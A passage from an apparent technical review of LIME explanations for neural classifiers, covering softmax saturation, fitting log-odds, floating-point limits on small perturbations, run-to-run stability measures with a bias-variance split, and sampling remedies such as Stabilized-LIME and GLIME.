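With more than two classes, the gradient of a probability gives more weight to likely rivals, as we saw earlier. The formula follows from the logarithm of the softmax, $\log p_c = s_c - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$. Inside the input's region, where $W_k$ holds the weights of class $k$, its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_c = W_c - \sum_k p_k W_k = \sum_k p_k\,(W_c - W_k) = \sum_k p_k\, D(c,k)$$

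The second step uses the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying by $p_c$ gives the gradient of the probability,

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_k p_k\, D(c,k)$$

where the term for $c$ itself is zero. Now let $q_k = p_k/(1-p_c)$ be rival $k$'s share of the probability that $c$ does not have. Then

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c) \sum_{k \neq c} q_k\, D(c,k)$$

The factor in front is the same as in the two-class case, and the shares $q_k$ determine the direction. Cong and colleagues' average $D(c)$ instead gives every rival an equal share.

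Suppose class $c$ has a logit of 5 and its rivals $a$ and $b$ have logits of 2 and −1, so that the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. Let $D(c,a)$ be (1, −1) and $D(c,b)$ be (−3, 5). Their equal average, $D(c)$, is (−1, 2). Class $a$ has 95 per cent of the rivals' total probability, so the gradient of $p_c$ is (0.038, −0.034). Both components have the opposite sign to those of $D(c)$, and the cosine similarity between the two explanations is −0.93.

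The two explanations disagree even without sampling error or a penalty, because $D(c)$ compares $c$ with an average rival, while the gradient mostly compares it with $a$. Multiplying all the logits by five would leave $b$ with less than a millionth of the rivals' probability, so the gradient would point almost exactly along $D(c,a)$. Anyone who tests default LIME against $D(c)$ will count this difference as an error of the surrogate. Comparing default LIME with the weighted sum of the $D(c,k)$ avoids that.

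### Whether saturation explains the OpenBox result

Chu and colleagues blame saturation for LIME's larger deficit on boots and bags in the feature-alteration test.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits with LIME's predictions being closer to the network's on the same pair. A flat surface is easy to predict but gives little information about the weights, so it would produce this combination.

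But the two datasets being compared differ in more than the networks' confidence. In the alteration test, the network for boots and bags had a test accuracy of 99.9 per cent and used 3 activation patterns, while the network for coats and pullovers had a test accuracy of 86.7 per cent and used 18. Confidence also affects the test's scores directly, whatever the quality of the ranking. Finally, Chu and colleagues cite probabilities from the ordinary network but ran the alteration test on the version with non-negative, sparse weights. That version's accuracy suggests that it was confident too, but a classifier can be accurate without extreme probabilities.

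A controlled test would change the confidence and nothing else:

1. Train one network and make copies with the last layer's weights and biases multiplied by, say, 0.2, 1 and 5. The copies make the same decisions and have the same linear regions.
2. Draw one set of perturbed samples for each input and use it for every copy.
3. Fit one surrogate to the probability and another to the log-odds, with the same sample weights and the same ridge penalty.
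4. Compare each surrogate's direction with the exact weights, using cosine similarity and the number of wrong signs. Lengths are no use here, because the exact weights grow with the multiplier.

The surrogate of the log-odds is the control. Its weights grow in proportion to the multiplier, so its direction stays the same. If the other surrogate's direction gets worse as the multiplier rises, saturation is the cause. With more than two classes, the test also needs the gradient of the probability as a second reference, because the multiplier changes how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

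*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind on gradient methods. Hao set the weights of a small recurrent network by hand so that it detected certain pairs of letters in a string. One parameter controlled how saturated the internal units were, and the network classified strings identically at every setting tested. As saturation rose, the heat map from multiplying the gradient by the input faded and then went blank. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path to the input, still gave non-zero scores at the highest setting, but their heat maps differed between nearly identical networks. The saturation was inside the network rather than in the softmax, and Hao did not test LIME, but the same design can be used to test LIME on a saturated softmax.

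### Fitting the log-odds instead

Fitting the surrogate to $\log(p_a/p_b)$, as in Cong and colleagues' modified LIME, removes the vanishing factor. If the neighbourhood is small enough and the fit has no penalty, the surrogate's coefficients at (1, 0.5) are then (2, 4) for the original network and (10, 20) for the rescaled one.

Fitting the logarithm of the probability is not enough when $p$ is close to 1, because its gradient, $\nabla p/p$, is then about as small as $\nabla p$. To compare one class with all the others, a user can fit the log-odds, $\log\bigl(p_c/(1-p_c)\bigr)$. Their gradient is $\sum_{k \neq c} q_k D(c,k)$, which has no factor that vanishes as $p_c$ approaches 0 or 1. With several rival classes, the log-odds curve slightly even within one region because the shares $q_k$ change from point to point, so the fit is exact only in the limit of a small neighbourhood.

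Someone with access to the network should take the logits directly and skip the softmax. An outside user has to reconstruct the log-odds from the returned probabilities, and a small error $\delta$ in $p$ becomes an error of about

$$\frac{\delta}{p(1-p)}$$

in the log-odds. Rounding to two decimals changes a probability by up to 0.005. At $p = 0.953$ this is an error of up to 0.11 in the log-odds, more than half the effect of raising $x_1$ by 0.1 in the original network. For the rescaled network, even seven decimals are too few. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 increases the log-odds from 15 to 15.1, but the service returns 0.9999997 and 0.0000003 both times.

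If rounding turns the smaller probability into zero, the log-odds are infinite. Programmers often prevent this by clipping, which replaces any probability below a floor such as $10^{-6}$ with the floor. But this floor caps the log-odds at 13.8, so the surface is flat again beyond that value. Near (1, 0.5) in the rescaled network, every sample would get the same clipped value and both weights would be zero. Leaving out the clipped samples is better. An unpenalised fit still recovers the exact weights if the remaining samples lie in the input's region and vary in every direction. If they come from several regions, leaving out the clipped samples shifts the average towards regions where the classifier is less confident.

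### Why very small steps fail

Shrinking the neighbourhood keeps samples inside the input's region, but eventually the differences between their log-odds become smaller than the rounding error. An estimated slope is a difference in log-odds divided by a step of size $h$. If each log-odds value has a rounding error of $\varepsilon$, the error in the slope can reach $2\varepsilon/h$, so it grows as the step shrinks.

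In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart. If we increase $x_1$ by $10^{-4}$ in the rescaled network at (1, 0.5), the log-odds rise by 0.001, about a thousand of these steps, so we can still measure the slope. If we increase $x_1$ by $10^{-8}$, the log-odds should rise by 0.0000001, which is too little to register. The change to the input is also lost, because 1.00000001 is stored as exactly 1.

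Cong and colleagues encountered this problem at a perturbation distance of $10^{-8}$, where every method with a fixed distance became less accurate. They attribute it to softmax saturation and to equations that become hard to solve numerically when the samples are nearly identical. Saturation is probably not the whole explanation. Floating-point numbers keep about the same number of significant digits when very small, so a class probability of 0.0000003 can be as precise, relative to its size, as one of 0.3. The ratio of the two returned probabilities therefore stays fairly accurate under saturation, whereas calculating the smaller probability as $1 - p$, where $p$ is the larger, loses most of its digits. Dividing by a tiny step also magnifies rounding errors, even when the classes are equally likely.

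The log-odds of a ReLU network are exactly linear within a region, so the best step is the largest one that keeps all the samples inside it. In a network with smooth activation functions, the user has to balance the error from curvature at large steps against the rounding error at small ones.

### Choosing which output to explain

One argument for fitting the surrogate to probabilities rather than log-odds is that people act on probabilities. A doctor would act the same way on a risk of 99.99997 per cent as on one of 99.99998 per cent. An explanation that gives every feature a tiny weight is therefore correct, and it is useful if the doctor wants to know whether a small measurement error could matter. Large log-odds weights could wrongly suggest that the prediction is sensitive to such errors. Fitting to probabilities also emphasises the more probable alternatives to the predicted class.

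*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) adds an argument based on training. The usual training loss for an input of class $c$ is $-\log p_c$, so the gradient of $p_c$ captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, unlike the gradient of the logit for class $c$ alone.

This adds to the earlier argument against explaining a single logit, which was that its gradient can include a term shared by all the classes. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) gives another reason. A logit can be read as an unnormalised log-density of the inputs in its class, so its gradient need not describe the choice between classes. These arguments don't apply to log-odds, because the shared term cancels and the gradient of the loss is itself a weighted sum of log-odds gradients, $-\sum_k p_k D(c,k)$.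 Lerma and Lucas also accept that methods prone to vanishing gradients may work better when applied before the softmax.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to respond to a planted pattern and checked whether explanations found it. Methods based on activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while methods that average gradients along a path did better with logits. For plain gradient methods, neither output was consistently better, although logits helped them locate the pattern. The choice of output made less difference on datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues left out LIME because they considered perturbation methods unreliable and computationally demanding, and their main comparison used single logits rather than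 log-odds. Their results are a reason to state which output an explanation refers to, but they do not show which one LIME should fit.

Logits can saturate even after the softmax is removed. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) gradually changed a plain baseline image into a photograph and tracked the logit of the correct class. In Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the logit made 90 per cent of its change in the first 28 per cent of the path, on average. The gradients from the rest of the path, where the logit was nearly flat, contributed about 2.5 times as much to the attribution as those from the first part, measured by the length of the attribution vector. Pixel rankings based on these later gradients were also less faithful in a removal test, scoring 0.157 against 0.284 for the earlier ones.

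This doesn't make the exact local classifier wrong, because its weights describe small changes to the image and a removal test makes large ones. But the photograph lies at the end of the flat stretch, so its exact weights may be a poor guide to what raised the logit. Fitting log-odds brings a surrogate closer to those weights, whether or not they are what the user needs.

A surrogate that will be compared with the exact local classifier should be fitted to the log-odds of two named classes. The explanation should then report the log-odds at the input alongside the weights, because large weights can have little effect on a probability close to 0 or 1. For example, with weights of (10, 20) and log-odds of 15, lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 reduces the log-odds to 13 but changes the probability by only 0.000002.

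## Measuring consistency across repeated samples

LIME draws new perturbed samples every time it runs, so two runs on the same prediction can return different explanations. A user can measure this variation without knowing the exact explanation. With the exact explanation, the user can also find out how much of LIME's error varies between runs and how much is the same in every run.

### A protocol for repeated runs

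A repeated-run test changes the random seed and nothing else:

1. Choose an input and two classes. Put the network in evaluation mode, because active dropout would add randomness of its own.
2. Fix the features, the sampling distribution, the number of samples, the kernel width, the penalty and the output that the surrogate fits.
3. Run the surrogate $R$ times with a different seed each time, and save all the weights.
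4. Compare the runs with each other.
5. Convert the weights to the units of the exact explanation, then compare each run and the average run with it.
6. Repeat the test on many inputs, because LIME can be stable on one and erratic on another.

For images, runs should reuse one segmentation to keep the features fixed. Some segmentation algorithms use random numbers, and if the patches change between runs, the runs no longer have a common list of features. Feature selection can also add variation. LIME gives a dropped feature a weight of zero, so a slight change in the samples can make a feature's weight jump to or from zero. For a comparison with exact weights, the surrogate should keep every feature.

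The studies below use between 10 and 50 runs. Ten runs are enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to measure its size precisely. If a weight is normally distributed across runs, the standard error of its estimated variance is about 47 per cent of the true variance with 10 runs and 20 per cent with 50.

### Measures of agreement between runs

Several measures look only at which features a run selects. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets from two runs, their Jaccard overlap is

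$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) average this over pairs of runs and call the result reiteration similarity. The measure is part of LEAF, their software for evaluating local linear explanations.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two indices, which they express as percentages. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) also compares sets, but it divides the number of shared features by $p$, the number that each run selects:

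$$\mathrm{VSI} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \frac{|A_a \cap A_b|}{p}$$

Two runs that select four features each and share three have a VSI of 75 per cent but a Jaccard overlap of 0.6. Both measures automatically reach their maximum if every run keeps all the features. Both also depend on how many features are available. Picking 8 of 10 features at random gives an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67, whereas picking 4 of 279 gives less than 0.01.

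The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares weights. For each weight in each run, Visani and colleagues compute a 95 per cent confidence interval, using the variance that regression theory gives for weighted ridge regression,

$$\hat\sigma^2\,(X^\top \Pi X + \lambda I)^{-1}\, X^\top \Pi X\, (X^\top \Pi X + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $X$ holds the samples, $\Pi$ their kernel weights on its diagonal, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the weighted sum of squared errors divided by $n-p$, for $n$ samples. For each feature they find the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

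The CSI can be high even when the weights vary widely across runs. Suppose the intervals are correct and each weight has a standard deviation of $s$ across runs. Two intervals fail to overlap only if the weights differ by more than $3.92s$, which happens in about 0.6 per cent of pairs. The CSI is then about 99.4 per cent whether $s$ is 0.01 or 10.

A low CSI means that the intervals are too narrow for the actual variation, which a narrow kernel can cause. If 50 of 5,000 samples have equal weight, the rest have none, and there is no penalty, the formula divides the squared errors by about 5,000 although only 50 samples contribute. The variance is then 100 times too small and the intervals are ten times too narrow, so only about 22 per cent of pairs of intervals would overlap. A low CSI is therefore a useful warning, but the standard deviation of each surrogate weight across runs is easier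 to interpret.

Other measures compare whole explanations. Mean pairwise cosine averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs, and mean pairwise Spearman correlation does the same with the rankings of the features. For two rankings of $n$ features without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. Kendall's $W$ compares all the runs at once. It adds up each feature's ranks over the runs to get a total $T_i$, then measures how far the totals are from their mean $\bar T$:

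$$W = \frac{12 \sum_i (T_i - \bar T)^2}{R^2 (n^3 - n)}$$

Kendall's $W$ is 1 if every run produces the same ranking. The mean pairwise Spearman correlation equals $(RW-1)/(R-1)$, where $R$ is the number of runs, so the two measures contain the same information. Random rankings have a mean correlation of zero but an average $W$ of $1/R$, which is 0.1 for ten runs.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking a user can trust the order. They estimate the distribution of each feature's weight over many runs and measure the separation between two distributions $p$ and $q$ by

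$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from each other by at least a chosen threshold, usually 0.9. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, a threshold of 0.9 requires the average weights to be at least 2.67 standard deviations apart.

An accurate explainer can fail this test when the exact weights are equal. In the worked network, they are (3, 3) when only the first hidden unit is on. Noisy estimates of equal weights always overlap, so a tie counts as unreliability under $k$-stability. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a completely unfaithful method can reach maximum stability. An explainer that returned (1, 5) for every input would do so.

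### Splitting the error into bias and spread

None of these measures uses the exact explanation. To include it, let $w_1, \dots, w_R$ be the weights from the runs, $\bar w$ their average and $D$ the exact weights. The error of one run is

$$w_r - D = (w_r - \bar w) + (\bar w - D)$$

Squaring the length of both sides and averaging over the runs gives two squared terms and a cross term,

$$\frac{2}{R} \sum_r (w_r - \bar w) \cdot (\bar w - D)$$

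The deviations $w_r - \bar w$ sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes, leaving

$$\frac{1}{R} \sum_r \lVert w_r - D \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar w - D \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{R} \sum_r \lVert w_r - \bar w \rVert^2$$

The mean squared error is the squared distance between the average run and the exact weights (the squared bias) plus the variance of the runs around their average. This split holds for squared distance but not for L1 distance.

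Take three invented runs at the input (1, 0.5) of the worked network, where the exact weights are (2, 4):

| Run | Weights | Squared distance from (2, 4) | Squared distance from the average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.4, 3.6) | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 2 | (2.6, 3.5) | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 3 | (2.5, 3.4) | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Average | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.513 | 0.013 |

The last row gives the average run, followed by the mean of each column of distances. The average run differs from the exact weight by 0.5 on each feature, so its squared distance is 0.50. The spread between runs adds 0.013, for a total of 0.513. About 97 per cent of the error is therefore common to all the runs.

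The agreement measures do not reveal that all three runs are wrong. The runs select the same features in the same order, so Jaccard overlap, VSI, Spearman correlation and Kendall's $W$ are all at their maximum, and the mean pairwise cosine is 0.999. The average weights are ten standard deviations apart, so the ranking is also fully $k$-stable.

With few runs, the measured bias is slightly too large because the average contains sampling noise. Computing the spread with $R-1$ in the denominator and subtracting $1/R$ of it from the squared distance corrects this. Here the spread becomes 0.02, and the corrected bias is 0.50 − 0.007 = 0.493. The correction matters most when the spread is large. Without it, ten runs of a noisy but unbiased surrogate would, on average, show a squared bias of one-tenth of the surrogate's spread.

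The remaining bias comes from the penalty and from a neighbourhood that extends beyond the input's region. Repeating the runs with the penalty set to zero shows how much each contributes.

### What the spread can reveal

Inside one linear region, an unpenalised least-squares fit to the log-odds on the raw features returns the exact weights from any $d+1$ or more samples in general position, where $d$ is the number of features. A different seed changes the samples but not the solution, so the weights should not vary between runs.

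If such a fit varies by more than rounding error, some samples must have left the region. The table shows what would happen on the worked network at (1, 0.5), with 1,000 equally weighted, normally distributed samples in each run:

| Standard deviation of the samples | Standard deviation of each weight across runs | Squared bias | Spread of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 |
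| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.637 | 0.0047 |

In the second row, about four runs in five return exactly (2, 4), because none of their samples crosses the border. The other runs include one or two samples from across the border, so their results differ slightly from (2, 4). In the last two rows, every run includes many samples from other regions, and the bias is about a hundred times the spread.

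Spread is therefore a good sign that samples crossed a border but a poor guide to how wrong the weights are. Drawing more samples per run makes it a worse guide, because the spread falls in proportion to the number of samples while the bias stays the same. With 100,000 samples of standard deviation 0.5, the weights would vary by only about 0.0025 but would still be wrong by 0.19 and 0.29.

A single run can detect the crossing too, as OpenAPI does with its extra query. Repeated runs also show how much the weights change with the samples.

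Spread can have other causes if the conditions above do not hold. A fit to the probability varies even within one region, because the softmax is nonlinear. A fit to binned features also varies, because samples in the same bin have different outputs. With fewer than $d+1$ samples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the set the software returns depends on the samples.

Weights can also be consistent between runs but wrong. We saw that a ridge penalty of 1 shrinks the weights on the worked network to (0.18, 0.36) when a run has 1,000 samples of standard deviation 0.01. These weights vary by about 0.013 and 0.016 between runs, which gives a spread of 0.0004, but the squared bias is 16.5. Even this small spread comes from the penalty, because the amount of shrinkage depends slightly on the samples.

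Reusing the same samples removes the spread between runs. If a program fixes the random seed or takes its samples from a stored list, every run produces the same explanation, even if the surrogate fits poorly.

### Repeated-run tests of LIME

Settings alone can determine whether LIME's runs agree. Visani and colleagues applied their two indices to a gradient-boosting model, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicted loan defaults from 20 features. They ran LIME ten times on one correctly classified customer and kept seven features. The explanations were stable with one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty but changed from run to run with another. They conclude that agreement between runs does not ensure that an explanation is close to the model. *OptiLIME* measures stability with the same two indices and balances it against $R^2$.

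In LEAF's tests, Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 100 records, for four datasets and six types of classifier, including a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They compared the sets of the top four and top eight features across runs. The neural network and a support vector machine were the hardest to explain consistently.

They then varied the network's size on a heart-risk dataset, using 500 records. Reiteration similarity tended to fall as the networks gained units or layers, though not steadily, and even some of the simpler networks had unstable explanations. Whether the network had classified a record correctly made little difference. Larger ReLU networks have more linear regions, which could explain the decline, but the test did not include a count of regions.

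SHAP was perfectly consistent on the dataset with ten features, because with so few features the software evaluates every combination. On the larger datasets it had to sample the combinations, and its explanations varied too. Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME.

In one example from Amparore and colleagues, SHAP selected the same four features in all 50 runs for a random forest that predicted caffeine use, while LIME's selection varied. Yet LIME scored 0.76 for prediction fidelity in the neighbourhood and SHAP scored 0.38. They note that this score favours LIME, which fits its surrogate to the same kind of neighbourhood. The example shows that an explanation method can be perfectly consistent and still have a low fidelity score, but it does not show that SHAP was wrong.

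A more recent paper, *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026), found that LIME's consistency varied widely between datasets. The classifiers it tested predict the outcome of a business process, such as a loan application, from the sequence of events so far. The test covered 22 datasets, with ten sequences from each and ten seeds per sequence. For a neural network, LIME's VSI ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 and tended to be lower on datasets with longer sequences (a rank correlation of −0.66), which give the surrogate more features to fit. For a tree-based classifier, the correlation was −0.16.

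These scores measure how similar sets of events are, which is slightly different from how stable LIME's weights are. Yaacov and colleagues built each set by adding events in LIME's order of importance until there were enough to determine the prediction. Large sets overlap by chance. On one dataset the sets contained 89 per cent of each sequence on average, so two random sets of that size would share about 89 per cent of their events. The VSI of 0.83 on that dataset is therefore no evidence of consistency.

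#### Document images

The choice of features can matter as much as the sampling. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on scanned documents. They compared superpixels from two standard algorithms (Quickshift and SLIC) with rectangular grids and with boxes drawn around the text by character-recognition software. Each run drew new samples but kept the same segmentation, and the surrogate had no penalty. Consistency is the mean pairwise Spearman correlation between runs. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as regions are restored to a blank page in order of importance.

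| Segmentation | Consistency | R² | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

Consistency rose with the number of samples and fell with the number of regions, as we would expect from the regression. If each region is visible in half of the samples, all samples count equally, and the number of samples $n$ is much larger than the number of regions, the standard error of a region's weight is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error of the surrogate's predictions. Cutting a text block into ten pieces leaves this standard error about the same but divides the block's effect among ten weights, so noise can easily change their order.

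The measures rank the segmentations differently. SLIC was far more consistent than Quickshift but had a lower $R^2$, and the 4 × 4 grid was the most consistent but scored below the text boxes on insertion. Each segmentation also defines different features, so higher consistency does not necessarily mean that LIME has estimated the same quantities more accurately.

The documents contain identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. In a sample of 60 images, the explanation based on text boxes ranked the code first in 15. SLIC placed the code among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and ranked it about 39th on average in the other 10. SLIC can therefore miss an important cue despite its fairly high consistency. However, the comparison favors text boxes because it includes only images where they ranked the code first.

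#### Inpainted images

Changing what replaces a hidden patch can make LIME less consistent and still improve its score on another test. LIME normally fills a hidden patch with its average colour. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) introduce LILI, which fills the patch with realistic content from LaMa, a network trained to complete pictures. They compared LILI with LIME and with LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting network, by running each method ten times on 100 ImageNet photographs, with InceptionV3 as the classifier and a fixed segmentation. For each photograph they computed Kendall's $W$ for the ten patches with the largest average weights.

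| Method | Kendall's W | Equivalent mean Spearman correlation | Saliency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.877 | −1.625 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.836 | −1.733 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.692 | −1.647 |

An explanation gets a better saliency score if the network can recognise the object from a small crop around the explanation's important patches. Both inpainting methods scored better than LIME on this measure but were less consistent.

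LIME always fills a given patch with the same colour, but an inpainting network's fill depends on which other patches are hidden. Lindl and colleagues suggest that the effect of hiding a patch therefore varies more from sample to sample with inpainting, and that a linear surrogate cannot represent this variation. They also enlarged the hidden areas by five pixels, so neighbouring patches overlapped.

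These correlations are not comparable with those for document images. Lindl and colleagues ranked only the ten most important patches, whereas Telnoff and colleagues ranked every region, including unimportant ones whose order is mostly noise.

#### Separated weights

Conti and colleagues ran four explainers 50 times on each of 50 records from four tabular datasets. For a random forest, SHAP was more $k$-stable than LIME on every record of two datasets, where its weights were practically identical in every run. The gap was smaller on heart-disease data, where SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on 74 per cent of the records and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP on 36 per cent, with ties counted in both figures. Five runs gave similar results to 50, except on one dataset, where using only five made the features look better separated than they were.

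None of the classifiers in this test was a neural network. LEAF, Telnoff and colleagues, Lindl and colleagues, and Yaacov and colleagues tested networks, but none compared the runs with exact weights. They measured the spread across runs or a related quantity, so their results do not show the bias.

### Comparing two inputs

Neighbour consistency compares the explanations of two similar inputs. Chu and colleagues tested it on their Fashion-MNIST networks by finding each image's nearest neighbour and computing the cosine similarity between the two explanations. The similarity was exactly 1 for about half of the images with OpenBox, and it was lower throughout with LIME. Cong and colleagues later repeated the test with OpenAPI, and its explanations were again more consistent than LIME's.

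OpenBox's perfect scores follow from its definition, since images in the same linear region share their exact weights. For images in different regions, the cosine similarity can take any value.

A perfect score is not always desirable. In the worked network, the inputs (0.76, 0.74) and (0.74, 0.76) are less than 0.03 apart but lie on opposite sides of a border. Their exact weights, (2, 4) and (3, 3), have a cosine of 0.949, so a surrogate that scored 1 on this pair would be wrong about at least one of the inputs. A surrogate's score should match the similarity between the two exact explanations.

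LIME's low scores have two possible causes. Each image gets its own random samples, so the explanations would differ even if the two images were identical. The weights LIME converges to may also differ between the images. Separating these causes requires running LIME more than once on each image.

Let $m_x$ and $m_y$ be the average weights over all possible runs at inputs $x$ and $y$, and let $V_x$ and $V_y$ be the spreads around them. For independent runs, the expected squared distance between one explanation of each input is

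$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_x - w_y \rVert^2 = \lVert m_x - m_y \rVert^2 + V_x + V_y$$

The spreads come from repeated runs at each input, again with $R-1$ in the denominator. The remaining term is the difference between the inputs, which we can estimate from the average runs:

$$\lVert m_x - m_y \rVert^2 \approx \lVert \bar w_x - \bar w_y \rVert^2 - \frac{V_x + V_y}{R}$$

The three earlier runs for (1, 0.5) average (2.5, 3.5). Three invented runs at the neighbour (0.9, 0.6), with values (2.7, 3.5), (2.6, 3.3) and (2.5, 3.4), average (2.6, 3.4). Each input has a spread of 0.02. The squared distance between the averages is 0.02, or about 0.007 after the correction. The expected squared distance between single runs is 0.007 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.047, and sampling noise accounts for about 86 per cent of it.

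The other 14 per cent comes from a difference between the surrogates' average weights for the two inputs. The network's exact weights are (2, 4) for both, because the inputs lie in the same region. The neighbour is closer to the border, so a surrogate with a wide neighbourhood would draw more of its samples from the other side, which would move its weights towards (3, 3).

A test that reports cosines can more simply compare the cosine between neighbouring images with the average cosine between repeated runs on the same image. If both are 0.7, the result is no evidence that the neighbouring images' explanations differ. Only a lower cosine between neighbours suggests that the explanation changed with the input, and the exact weights then show whether the network's local behaviour changed too.

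## Reducing sampling error and what it leaves uncorrected

Most published remedies for LIME are designed to make repeated runs agree. This reduces the spread of the weights around their average, but a remedy brings that average closer to the exact weights only if it also changes what the surrogate converges to.

### Drawing more samples

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ask how many samples LIME needs before another run would choose the same features. We call their method by its full name, Stabilized-LIME, because Gaudel and colleagues published an unrelated method a year later with the same abbreviation, S-LIME.

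The method works on LIME's lasso step, which adds features to the surrogate one at a time. Each time, lasso picks the feature most strongly correlated with the residuals, the part of the classifier's output that the features chosen so far do not account for. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two highest correlations, estimated from $n$ samples. If they are close, a fresh set of samples could reverse their order. Stabilized-LIME accepts the leading feature only if

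$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

where $v/n$ is the estimated variance of the gap and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent chance of reversal. The factor of 2 allows for sampling noise in both the current run and the imagined repeat. If the gap is only $Z$ of these standard errors, the method starts again with about

$$n' = n \left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z}\right)^2$$

samples. A gap of 0.8 standard errors at 1,000 samples therefore calls for about 4,200. If two features have equal weights, no number of samples can separate them, so the user also sets a maximum.

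Zhou and colleagues tested Stabilized-LIME on a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. They ran each explainer 20 times on two patients' records and compared the top five features. For the two patients, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.26 and 0.18 with LIME, which used 1,000 samples, and 1.0 and 0.78 with Stabilized-LIME, which could use up to 100,000.

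Another of their tests had known local weights. The model was the formula

$$f(x) = 20(x_3 - 0.05)^2 + 5x_5 + 5.2x_4 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$$

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Stabilized-LIME chose the same features in all 20 runs, while LIME's overlap fell to 0.82 for the top two. But Zhou and colleagues report only the agreement between runs. They give the expected order as $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$, $x_5$, whereas the slopes at this point are about 18.0 for $x_3$, 11.3 for $x_2$ and 10.9 for $x_1$, which puts $x_2$ second. Choosing $x_1$ every time and choosing $x_2$ every time would both score 1.0, so the result does not show whether the method found the right feature.

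Zhou and colleagues say they aim to reduce only sampling variance. For the worked network at (1, 0.5), with 1,000 samples of standard deviation 0.5, this variance made up about 1 per cent of the mean squared error, so more samples could barely reduce the error.

### Moving the distance weights into the sampling

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's instability to its kernel. The paper's formula gives an image with $k$ hidden patches a weight of $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$. At a kernel width of $\sigma = 0.25$, an image with one hidden patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with 10 of its 20 patches hidden has about $10^{-70}$. LIME hides each patch with probability one-half, so with 20 patches only about one sample in 50,000 has fewer than two hidden. Nearly all the samples therefore have almost no weight, and the ridge penalty pulls the surrogate's coefficients to zero.

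This account does not fit the LIME package's default settings, although 0.25 is the default width for images. The package uses cosine distance, so an image with half its patches hidden keeps a weight of about 0.50. The distance in Tan and colleagues' formula grows with the number of hidden patches, so the same width has a very different effect.

Where the weights really are tiny, GLIME has a sensible remedy. Its binomial version hides patches less often and weights all the samples equally. It keeps each patch with probability

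$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

which reproduces the distribution that LIME's weights were meant to create. At a width of 1, each patch stays visible 73 per cent of the time. With 20 patches, 1,000 samples and a penalty of 1, LIME with their kernel would keep only about 9 per cent of each slope, and the binomial version would keep 99.5 per cent. Both converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows, so the gain is in spread and shrinkage. The error from replacing whole patches remains.

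Tan and colleagues prove that the binomial version is within a distance $\epsilon$ of its limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $n$ exceeds a constant times

$$\frac{d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of patches. Their corresponding figure for LIME is

$$\frac{d^9\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

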